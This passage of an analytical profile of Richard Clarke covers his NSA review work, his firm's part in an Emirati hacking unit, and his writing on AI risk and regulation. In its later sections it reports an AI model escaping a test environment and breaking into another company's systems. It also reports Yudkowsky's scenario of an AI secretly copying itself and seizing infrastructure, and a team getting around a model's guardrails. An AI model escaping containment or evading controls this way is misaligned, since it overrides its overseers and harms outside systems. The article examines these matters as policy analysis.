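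The best-known part of the report covers the phone records the NSA held under Section 215 of the surveillance law. The records listed who called whom and when, but not what anyone said. Clarke, Morell and colleagues (2013), in *Liberty and Security in a Changing World*, explain how analysts searched them. An analyst started with a "seed" number that the NSA had reason to link to a foreign terrorist organization. The first search, or "hop", produced every number in contact with the seed over the past five years. The second hop did the same for each of those numbers. If a typical number has 100 contacts, two hops reach 10,000 numbers, and a third, which analysts rarely made, reaches a million.

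In 2012 the NSA searched 288 seeds and sent the FBI twelve tips. The group concluded that the program was "not essential to preventing attacks" and that the government could have obtained the same information in time with ordinary orders for particular records. The NSA had also argued that even a search that found nothing was useful, because it suggested that a suspect had no accomplices in the country. The group was cautious about this argument too, since the program held only part of the records of a few phone companies.

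The NSA had also broken the rules. In 2009 a surveillance court judge learned that for two and a half years the agency had checked incoming records against a list of numbers, almost 90 percent of which did not meet the required standard of suspicion. The judge blamed misunderstanding, not bad intent. Good Morning America reported that the panel found no actual evidence of abuse and credited the NSA's wider work with preventing attacks. The panel therefore opposed bulk collection largely because it feared that officials might one day decide that such a database was "there for the plucking".

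Swire thought the finding carried weight because senior intelligence and counterterrorism experts had reached it after top-secret briefings. Defenders of the program could no longer easily say that its critics would change their minds if they knew the secrets. Clarke's signature added to the finding's credibility because he had often favoured more surveillance. He had urged the 9/11 Commission to support a domestic intelligence service, and in 2012 he proposed in *The New York Times* that the government scan internet traffic for stolen files leaving the country.

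The White House's *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (2013) summarizes the report's 46 recommendations. The table shows what happened to some of the main ones.

| Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Leave bulk phone records with the companies or another private body, and require a court order to search them (5) | Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. The NSA dropped the narrower replacement in 2019, and its legal authority lapsed in 2020 |
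| Create an advocate for privacy who can intervene in the surveillance court (28) | The same law set up a panel of outside experts, but the court decides when to hear from them |
| Protect the privacy of foreigners (13 and 14) | Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 28 in 2014. Joe Biden replaced most of it with a fuller order in 2022 |
| Support strong encryption (29) | Obama did not adopt this in full, and Swire was still asking for it in 2015 |
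| Stop putting one person in charge of both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command (24) | Obama kept the joint post |

Counts of how many recommendations succeeded differ widely. Swire said in 2014 that the administration had told the group it accepted about 70 percent of them "either in letter or in spirit", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *White House Accepted Bulk of NSA Reforms*, though "in spirit" is a generous standard. Two years after the report, the *Presidential Review Scorecard* from EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, gave full marks to nine recommendations, partial marks to nine and zero to the other 28. But EPIC could judge only what was public, and its zeros include nine proposals about security clearances and classified networks, where much of the work would be secret.

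Clarke kept arguing for strong encryption after the group disbanded. When the FBI tried to make Apple weaken the security of a dead terrorist's iPhone after the 2015 San Bernardino shootings, he sided with Apple. He told Mother Jones that failed encryption could do more harm to security and the economy than terrorists ever could.

### Zero-days and Section 702

Recommendation 30 dealt with zero-days, software flaws that the maker doesn't know about and so has had no time to fix. An intelligence agency that finds one can report it, which makes everybody safer, or keep it secret and use it to break into a target's computers. But if the agency keeps it secret, criminals or other governments may find the same flaw. Clarke and his colleagues thought that fixing flaws in widely used software was almost always in the national interest. They allowed a brief exception for urgent intelligence needs,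 after a review run by the National Security Council staff with senior officials from all the relevant departments.

In April 2014 officials told *The New York Times* that Obama had decided the NSA should reveal major flaws in most circumstances. Clarke and Swire wrote in *The Daily Beast* that the president had accepted their recommendation. In Lawfare's *Did President Obama Accept Recommendation 30?*, Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who had served in Bush's Justice Department, pointed out that the policy covered only "major" flaws and made exceptions for law enforcement as well as national security. He was right that these exceptions were wider than the group's. The rules the White House published in November 2017 have several departments decide together whether to disclose a flaw, much as the group wanted, but they also let the government keep one secret for longer than "briefly",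 with a yearly review.

Another of the group's proposals is still disputed in 2026. Section 702 of the surveillance law lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad, which inevitably include some they exchange with Americans. Recommendation 12 would have required a warrant to search this material for a particular American's messages, except to prevent death or serious injury. Congress has never adopted it, and the House narrowly rejected a warrant requirement in 2024.

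In June 2026 Congress failed to agree on a renewal and let Section 702 lapse, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The surveillance continued under yearly certifications that the surveillance court had approved on March 17. These remain valid until March 2027 even without the statute, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. The court settled that point in 2008, when Yahoo refused an order during an earlier lapse and lost. EPIC blamed the deadlock on Republican leaders' refusal to allow votes on meaningful reforms.

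### The Emirati surveillance unit

Good Harbor began helping the United Arab Emirates (UAE) to spy five years before the Review Group met. Reuters reported this in December 2019, drawing on more than 10,000 documents and over a dozen interviews, and Fox Business republished the report as *White House veterans helped Arab Monarchy build secret surveillance unit*.

Clarke had known Sheikh Mohammed bin Zayed, who became the de facto ruler of the United Arab Emirates, since the months before the 1991 Gulf War. The sheikh had helped him get permission for American bombing runs in Emirati airspace, and Clarke later defended a $682 million arms sale to the UAE before Congress. Clarke's firm, Good Harbor, went on to win contracts to protect the country's ports, airports and nuclear projects. In 2008 Clarke recommended that the UAE create an agency like the NSA to track terrorists, and the Emiratis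 hired Good Harbor to help build it.

The unit, codenamed DREAD, started work in a building at an Abu Dhabi airport. Good Harbor brought in eight contractors from SRA International, an American company that had worked for the NSA. (Clarke was later a senior adviser to SRA, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee.) The contractors were supposed to train Emiratis and then leave the hacking to them, but some trainees struggled or lost interest, and the Americans did almost everything except the final keystroke. After Christmas 2009 they broke into the home network of a suspected extremist. The Emiratis thought this might have prevented an attack. Good Harbor withdrew by the end of 2010, and the SRA executive on the project took over with a new company, CyberPoint.

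The unit, now also known as Project Raven, grew to as many as 40 Americans under CyberPoint. After the Arab Spring protests of 2011, its targets increasingly included critics of the monarchy, rival governments and officials of FIFA, the world football body. In 2012 it broke into the email of a German pro-democracy foundation, which the UAE then expelled. DarkMatter, an Emirati company, had taken over by 2016. In 2017 the hackers broke into the email of Loujain al-Hathloul, a Saudi women's rights activist. Emirati forces later arrested her and flew her to Saudi Arabia, where her brother says security forces tortured her. In 2021 three former American operatives agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle US charges over hacking for the UAE.

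Clarke told Reuters that the purpose had been to fight al-Qaeda and that the State Department and the NSA had approved the plan. "The NSA wanted it to happen," he said. The NSA did not answer questions about this. Clarke said he had seen little of the program himself and that his partner Paul Kurtz, another former White House official, ran the contract day to day. Kurtz said he knew "next to none" of the daily activities and felt revulsion at what the unit became.

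The worst abuses came after Good Harbor left, and nothing in the investigation ties Clarke to them. The lack of safeguards at the start is harder to excuse. When Reuters asked whether he had worried that the UAE would use the unit against dissidents, Clarke answered that the "overarching concern" was al-Qaeda, which doesn't really address the question. He had told the 9/11 Commission that Americans would fear a domestic intelligence service as a "secret police" and that it would have to respect civil liberties. The danger was greater in the UAE, which had no free press and no parliament able to restrain its security services. His reputation also mattered, because four former operatives said the involvement of people like Clarke had convinced them the work was legitimate.

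### Other interests

Clarke chaired the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, for ten years. In 2017 *The Intercept* published leaked emails from the UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, about a secret Emirati gift of $20 million to the institute, more than its annual budget. NoonPost connects Clarke with the gift and describes his Emirati work as part of a wider pattern of the UAE recruiting former American officials. The gift doesn't prove that the UAE dictated the institute's research, but Clarke has long business and institutional ties to one of the Gulf states he comments on.

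He has also advised companies that sell security and surveillance technology, including Versive, which used AI to detect intruders on corporate networks. In August 2021 he joined the advisory board of Clearview AI, which gathers photographs of faces from the internet and sells face recognition to police forces. That was an odd role for someone who had warned in 2013 against the mass collection of personal information, although the Review Group's warning was about collection by the government.

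Paladin Capital, which invests in cybersecurity companies, lists Clarke in its Strategic Advisory Group. Its biography of him dates from 2025 or later, because it says he has served on the board of Claritev, a health-care company that adopted that name in 2025. The biography does not mention Clearview or Versive, so of these three advisory roles only the one at Paladin is clearly recent. Paladin stands to gain when companies spend more on security, as Clarke has urged them to do since 2002. He was giving that advice before he had any commercial reason to, but his figures on how much spending is enough still need support from people with no financial interest in security spending.

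## How did Clarke come to write about AI, and what does he say about it?

Clarke's 2007 thriller included software that writes other software, but ten years later he still needed persuading that AI was dangerous. R. P. Eddy talked him into covering it in *Warnings* (2017). By 2026 Clarke was calling on the US government to regulate how companies build and test AI.

### A thriller about self-writing software

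*Breakpoint* (2007) takes place over a few days in March 2012. According to Publishers Weekly's review, researchers are developing Living Software, a huge program that moves around the internet correcting errors and writing new software without human oversight. They plan to connect volunteers to it as part of a project to reverse-engineer the brain. Other laboratories are growing children with extra chromosomes. One reader's notes add that the parents are very rich, that the extra chromosomes can be triggered later to provide certain abilities, and that the software is now beyond human understanding.

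In *Breakpoint*, someone starts blowing up internet connections and killing scientists, and Washington suspects China. According to *Before Volt Typhoon, There Was Breakpoint*, an admiring recent essay, the culprits turn out to be people who object to remaking the human species, and an internet billionaire pays for their attacks. The essay suggests that Clarke modelled the billionaire on Bill Joy, a founder of Sun Microsystems who published a famous warning about new technologies in 2000. The killers are therefore people who fear the technology, and they do much of their damage through badly protected computer networks, which were already Clarke's subject.

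In an essay for the bookseller Powell's, Clarke explained that thrillers reach a broader audience than documentaries do. He also admitted to "real difficulty" in imagining the world more than five years ahead, but he called his novel "meant to be predictive", according to a Booklist review quoted on BookBrowse. Its predictions for 2012 were much too early. Software that writes software is now ordinary, but nobody has yet bred children with designer chromosomes.

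### The method of *Warnings*

Clarke and Eddy use the name "Cassandra" for an expert who correctly foresees a disaster and is ignored. The name comes from the Trojan princess whose true prophecies nobody believed. Their book profiles 14 people, half of whom turned out to be right. Charlie Allen, an American intelligence officer, warned in July 1990 that Iraq was about to invade Kuwait. Ivor van Heerden, a hurricane researcher, said before Hurricane Katrina that the levees in New Orleans were too weak. Harry Markopolos, a Boston accountant, repeatedly gave the Securities and Exchange Commission calculations to show that Bernie Madoff's investment fund was a fraud. The other half gave warnings that had not been proved right or wrong by 2017, on subjects such as asteroids, sea-level rise, gene editing and AI.

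Clarke and Eddy used the cases where the warning was right to draw up a checklist called the Cassandra Coefficient. It has 24 factors under four headings, and the user scores each heading high, medium, low or absent.

| Heading | Some of the factors |
|---|---|
| The warning | Nothing like it has happened before; it sounds like the plot of a film |
| The decision-makers | Nobody is clearly responsible; they have an agenda of their own; they dislike the remedy on ideological grounds |
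| The expert | Has a proven record in the field; relies on data; feels a personal duty to speak up |
| The critics | Reject the warning or ask for more study without showing that the data are wrong |

Some of this comes from Clarke's own experience. On The Jordan Harbinger Show, he used two of the factors, the lack of a precedent and the fixed agenda, to explain why the Bush administration was slow to act on his al-Qaeda warnings.

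The checklist mixes up whether a warning is true with whether people will accept it. Clarke told Big Think that it helps to show "who's right and who's Chicken Little", but the reviewer for The Washington Times (2017) described it as a way to estimate whether people will accept a warning. The reviewer's description better fits most of the factors under the first two headings, which explain why officials ignore warnings. Being ignored is not evidence of being right, because a crank's warning can also sound like a film plot and have nobody in charge of dealing with it. Only the headings on the expert and the critics have much to do with whether the warning is true.

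Clarke and Eddy also proposed a National Warning Office in the Executive Office of the President. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke wrote that the office should look across all departments for possible disasters that no part of the government was working on, and protect qualified experts who dissent.

### Yudkowsky and superintelligence

Clarke didn't want AI in the book at first. He told Big Think in 2017 that he had said to Eddy, "I don't think this is a problem", because anyone could unplug a computer that misbehaved. "Obviously I didn't understand the issue," he added. Eddy changed his mind by pointing to the people who were worried, including Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Clarke acknowledged that none of them was an expert in AI, even though the book is about trusting experts. Their concern only persuaded him to consider the subject. He and Eddy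 then looked for a specialist and settled on Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who had made the dangers of superintelligence his life's work.

Clarke and Eddy set out Yudkowsky's case in a 2017 article for the technology site GeekWire. An AI that can improve its own program becomes better at improving it, so it could pass human intelligence and keep going, perhaps very quickly. Humans dominate other species because they are the smartest, so they would survive only if a smarter AI allowed it. The AI might secretly copy itself to servers around the world, seize control of power and telephone systems, and influence people without their noticing. It could do harm without hating anyone because, in Yudkowsky's words, "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else."

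Yudkowsky proposes what he calls friendly AI, a system that its designers give something like ethics from the start, because he thinks it is too late to add safeguards once an AI can rewrite itself broadly. He told Clarke and Eddy that superintelligence could be five, forty or sixty years away and that nobody knew which, so waiting to see was no use. He also expected to fail. Clarke told Big Think that Yudkowsky wanted governments to agree on limits for AI by international treaty, with inspections to make sure no system escaped those limits.

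The chapter has mistakes. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), by a blogger who picks stocks for a living, quotes its claim that nearly every expert expected an "intelligence explosion" within seventy years, when fewer than half did. The reviewer suspected that Clarke and Eddy had confused this with forecasts of human-level AI, but thought the claim would be too strong even for those. Clarke and Eddy also wrote that Yudkowsky envisioned "checks and balances" to keep a growing AI under control. The reviewer compared this to mice trying to control humans by setting up checks and balances among them. Still, the review calls the chapter a fairly good portrait of Yudkowsky's concerns, and better than most summaries by outsiders.

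It is harder to say whether Clarke and Eddy agreed with Yudkowsky, but on balance Clarke was asking people to listen to him, not endorsing his forecast. In the GeekWire article, Clarke and Eddy ask whether Yudkowsky is a Cassandra and don't answer. Clarke told The Jordan Harbinger Show that readers could judge the present-day cases for themselves, and told Big Think that people like Yudkowsky "need to be listened to" even when most experts disagree with them. In the Gazette he went further and wrote that the experts being ignored today were "very likely to be right", but he meant the group as a whole, not those warning about AI in particular.

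Eddy has since moved closer to Yudkowsky's views. He endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, in a statement that begins "This is our warning." Clarke is not among the book's listed endorsers.

### How often are such people wrong?

Clarke and Eddy chose their past cases because the warner turned out to be right. These cases can show what successful warners have in common, but not how many mistaken warners share those qualities. The reviewer Bayesian Investor makes this point about the financial analyst in the book who foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008. According to the review, thousands of similarly competent people are always warning about problems at some company, and the reviewer ignores most of them because the good warnings look too much like the bad ones. *Warnings* only briefly covers famous false alarms, such as the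 famines that some writers predicted for the 1970s.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1,000 experts warn of disasters and 20 of them are right. If all 20 fit Clarke and Eddy's profile, but so do 200 of the 980 who are wrong, an expert who fits the profile has only a 9 percent chance of being right (20 out of 220). If only two of the mistaken experts fit it, the chance is 91 percent. Nobody can learn which case is closer to the truth by studying only the 20 who were right.

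Bayesian Investor also tried the checklist on Madoff, one of the book's own examples of a correct warning. The reviewer scored the expert high, the decision-makers moderate, and the warning and the critics low, and concluded that the method would have given warnings about Madoff a somewhat low priority. Clarke and Eddy might well have scored the case differently, but the checklist is not a reliable filter if its results depend so much on who fills it in.

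Clarke came closest to a reply at a 2017 talk reported in MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*. He said that real Cassandras give their data to other experts and ask them to prove it wrong, and nobody can. This test excludes people who have only a premonition, but it works badly for superintelligence, because nobody has built one and there are no data about how it behaves. Clarke had met a similar problem with James Hansen, a climate scientist who expects the sea to rise much faster than the UN forecasts. When Clarke said that nobody could replicate his results, Hansen asked whether he was supposed to melt Greenland several times. Hansen was right that proof may come too late, but without it Clarke can't apply the test he relies on.

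Clarke also sometimes keeps a claim open just because he can't rule it out, a standard that almost any warning about the future would meet. He told The Jordan Harbinger Show that he had looked into a theory that the journalist Michael Hastings was murdered and did not die in an ordinary car crash. He could neither prove nor disprove it, so he thought it had to stay open.

His better argument is for starting with inexpensive steps. He advises leaders to have experts check the data, then watch the problem and plan for it, and to spend more only as the evidence grows. If the first steps are cheap, a 9 percent chance of a catastrophe is more than enough reason to take them. Even Bayesian Investor thought a warning office cheap enough to try, though without much hope that it would make a difference. But Yudkowsky's treaty would mean giving up a great deal for nothing if the danger turned out to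 be imaginary, so the argument supports studying Yudkowsky's warning much more clearly than it supports his remedy.

The book's present-day cases are a fairer test, since Clarke and Eddy picked them before knowing the outcome. One was a pandemic, and Covid-19 appeared less than three years after publication. That counts in the book's favour, but many specialists had been expecting a pandemic, so identifying the risk did not require a special method.

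### Between the warning and the essays

*The Fifth Domain* (2019) also has a chapter on AI, but Clarke and Knake are concerned mainly with its use in attacking and defending computer networks, not with superintelligence. Defenders can use AI to spot intruders, and attackers can use it to find weaknesses faster. Clarke had a business interest in the defensive side as an adviser to Versive.

In 2022 Clarke returned to fiction with *Artificial Intelligencia*, which Rare Bird Books published and Simon & Schuster distributes. The publisher's biography describes his White House post, so the author is this Richard Clarke and not a namesake. The hero, Wei Bao, is a Chinese police detective who created the world's most advanced surveillance system. He stumbles on a plot that has taken control of the cameras and computers tracking billions of people, some of whom seem to exist only in cyberspace, and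 an even more powerful program starts hunting him. As in *Breakpoint*, the main question is who controls the computers.

### June 2026: the export controls

Clarke's most detailed writing on AI policy is in two essays for Smerconish.com, broadcaster Michael Smerconish's news and opinion site. He wrote the first, *Administration’s Failed Attempt to Control Export of AI* (2026), in June, days after the government cut off access to a new model from the AI company Anthropic. In his account, a team at Amazon had found a way around the model's guardrails, the rules and filters meant to make it refuse dangerous requests. Users could then get it to find security flaws in software. Amazon's chief executive called the Trump administration, and the Commerce Department barred anyone who was not a US citizen from using the model. Anthropic could not enforce this, so it withdrew the model from everyone.

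Clarke thought that senior officials had panicked without consulting the government's own specialists in AI safety, who worked in the same department. He drew four lessons:

1. Nobody can realistically control access to a model once it leaves the laboratory.
2. Foreigners can get at software available in the United States by routing their connection through an American network, or by carrying a copy out on a hard drive.
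3. Users can get round most models' guardrails to some degree, unless the company makes them a priority and watches for attempts as they happen.
4. Countries need to agree on standards for guardrails and testing, apply them and verify them, for Chinese models too. Otherwise malicious users will simply switch to a model without restrictions.

The first two lessons fit some models better than others. A model that runs only on its owner's computers, as Anthropic's does, can't be copied onto a hard drive unless somebody steals the underlying files. Anthropic also showed that a company can cut off access, though only by cutting off everyone. Clarke's stronger point is that rivals were close behind. He wrote that OpenAI already offered something similar, and cited "credible reports" that a Chinese team had made a fairly good copy while the model was public.

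He also said it was a safe bet that the controls would not survive through July. They were gone by June 30, as he noted in his next essay. But he was predicting how long the administration would stand by an unworkable order, and being right about that doesn't prove that every control on AI would fail.

Clarke supported his case with a story from around 1990, when he was assistant secretary of state. He says he was told to stop the export of publicly available encryption software, which was on the government's list of munitions. He took it off the list instead, after pointing out that anyone could carry the code abroad "on a thumb drive". Thumb drives did not go on sale until 2000, so he must have meant a floppy disk or similar.

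Clarke's claim about the list matters more than his slip about the drive. Strong encryption software was still on the munitions list after he left the State Department in 1992. Federal prosecutors spent three years in the mid-1990s investigating Phil Zimmermann because a popular encryption program he wrote had spread abroad. The government moved commercial encryption off the list only at the end of 1996. It had loosened the rules for some weaker products in 1992, so Clarke may be remembering that narrower decision. The history still supports his general point, because encryption spread around the world while the controls were in force.

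### July 2026: what the government should do

In late July Clarke wrote a guide for lay readers, *De-Mythosing the AI Debates on Regulation* (2026). The title refers to Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its skill at hacking. The first of the guide's four subjects is distillation, in which a competitor asks a model millions of questions and trains a cheaper one on the answers. Anthropic had accused the Chinese company Alibaba of doing this through nearly 29 million exchanges and thousands of fraudulent accounts. Clarke wants the United States to ban the sale of foreign AI products based on such theft. Regulators, and perhaps the intelligence agencies, would identify those products. He would leave other Chinese AI on the market because competition keeps prices down. His June essay suggests that a ban would not stop hackers from downloading a distilled model, though it would stop American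 companies from buying one.

Clarke argues that the administration's voluntary reviews are not enough, because a model that refuses to explain how to make a biological weapon may still contain the knowledge. He wants developers to remove it, and says researchers have shown how to do so by "gradient masking", at some extra expense. The term usually refers to a weak defence against inputs designed to fool a model, but a newer technique, selective gradient masking, comes close to what he describes. During training, developers steer what the model learns from certain texts into one part of the network, which they later delete. This removes the knowledge from the model, whereas Clarke writes of removing it from the training data. Researchers first demonstrated the technique on models far smaller than the ones he wants to regulate.

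He also wants the government to set standards for guardrails by looking inside the models. Without a way to check the models, he writes, guardrails are like "highway barriers made of balsa wood". He recommends mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal computations produce a model's answers. Clarke writes that most leading developers "do not do this", but several have research teams working on it. Those teams can explain only parts of what a large model does, so no company could yet comply with a law requiring a complete audit. Clarke is right, though, that developers often can't tell how a model reached an answer or whether it is deceiving them.

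Open weights means releasing a model's learned numerical parameters so that anyone can run or alter it. Clarke describes this, a little inaccurately, as releasing "the coding". He sees the appeal for companies that want a cheap, specialized tool and don't want to hand their data to a large AI firm. He worries that these models usually come without guardrails, and that most are Chinese and might contain a back door for the Chinese government. He suggests requiring some guardrails and scanning for back doors. Neither measure would fully solve these problems, because anyone who has the weights can train the guardrails away, and a back door is much harder to find in billions of parameters than in ordinary code.

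Clarke repeats that the June order restricting access made no sense, because foreigners had helped to build the models and American hackers were just as dangerous. He thinks even a better-designed restriction would probably fail, because other companies, some of them Chinese, have tools almost as powerful. He expects a restriction to work only if it keeps a model off the internet and every network connected to it. Earlier that month, an OpenAI model had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broken into another company's systems.

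Clarke's most ambitious proposal is therefore that companies should do any work on superintelligence in "escape-proof environments", under standards that the government writes and enforces, as it does for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. His 2003 cybersecurity strategy, by contrast, took a voluntary approach, and he doubts that the Trump administration will accept the new proposal. It also resembles the inspections that Yudkowsky wanted in 2017, although Clarke does not mention human extinction in either essay.

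The comparison with laboratories has two weaknesses. The first is that American biosafety rules are strictest for laboratories that hold certain listed pathogens or take federal money, and they leave gaps for private work outside those categories. Private companies are paying for the race to superintelligence, so a close copy of the rules could miss the projects Clarke has in mind. The second is that a superintelligent program, unlike a virus, might look for flaws in its container or persuade somebody to let it out. Bayesian Investor's point about the mice applies here too. Enforced standards could still prevent today's models from escaping through careless containment. Outside security experts attributed the July escape to a basic containment failure, not to great cleverness by the model.
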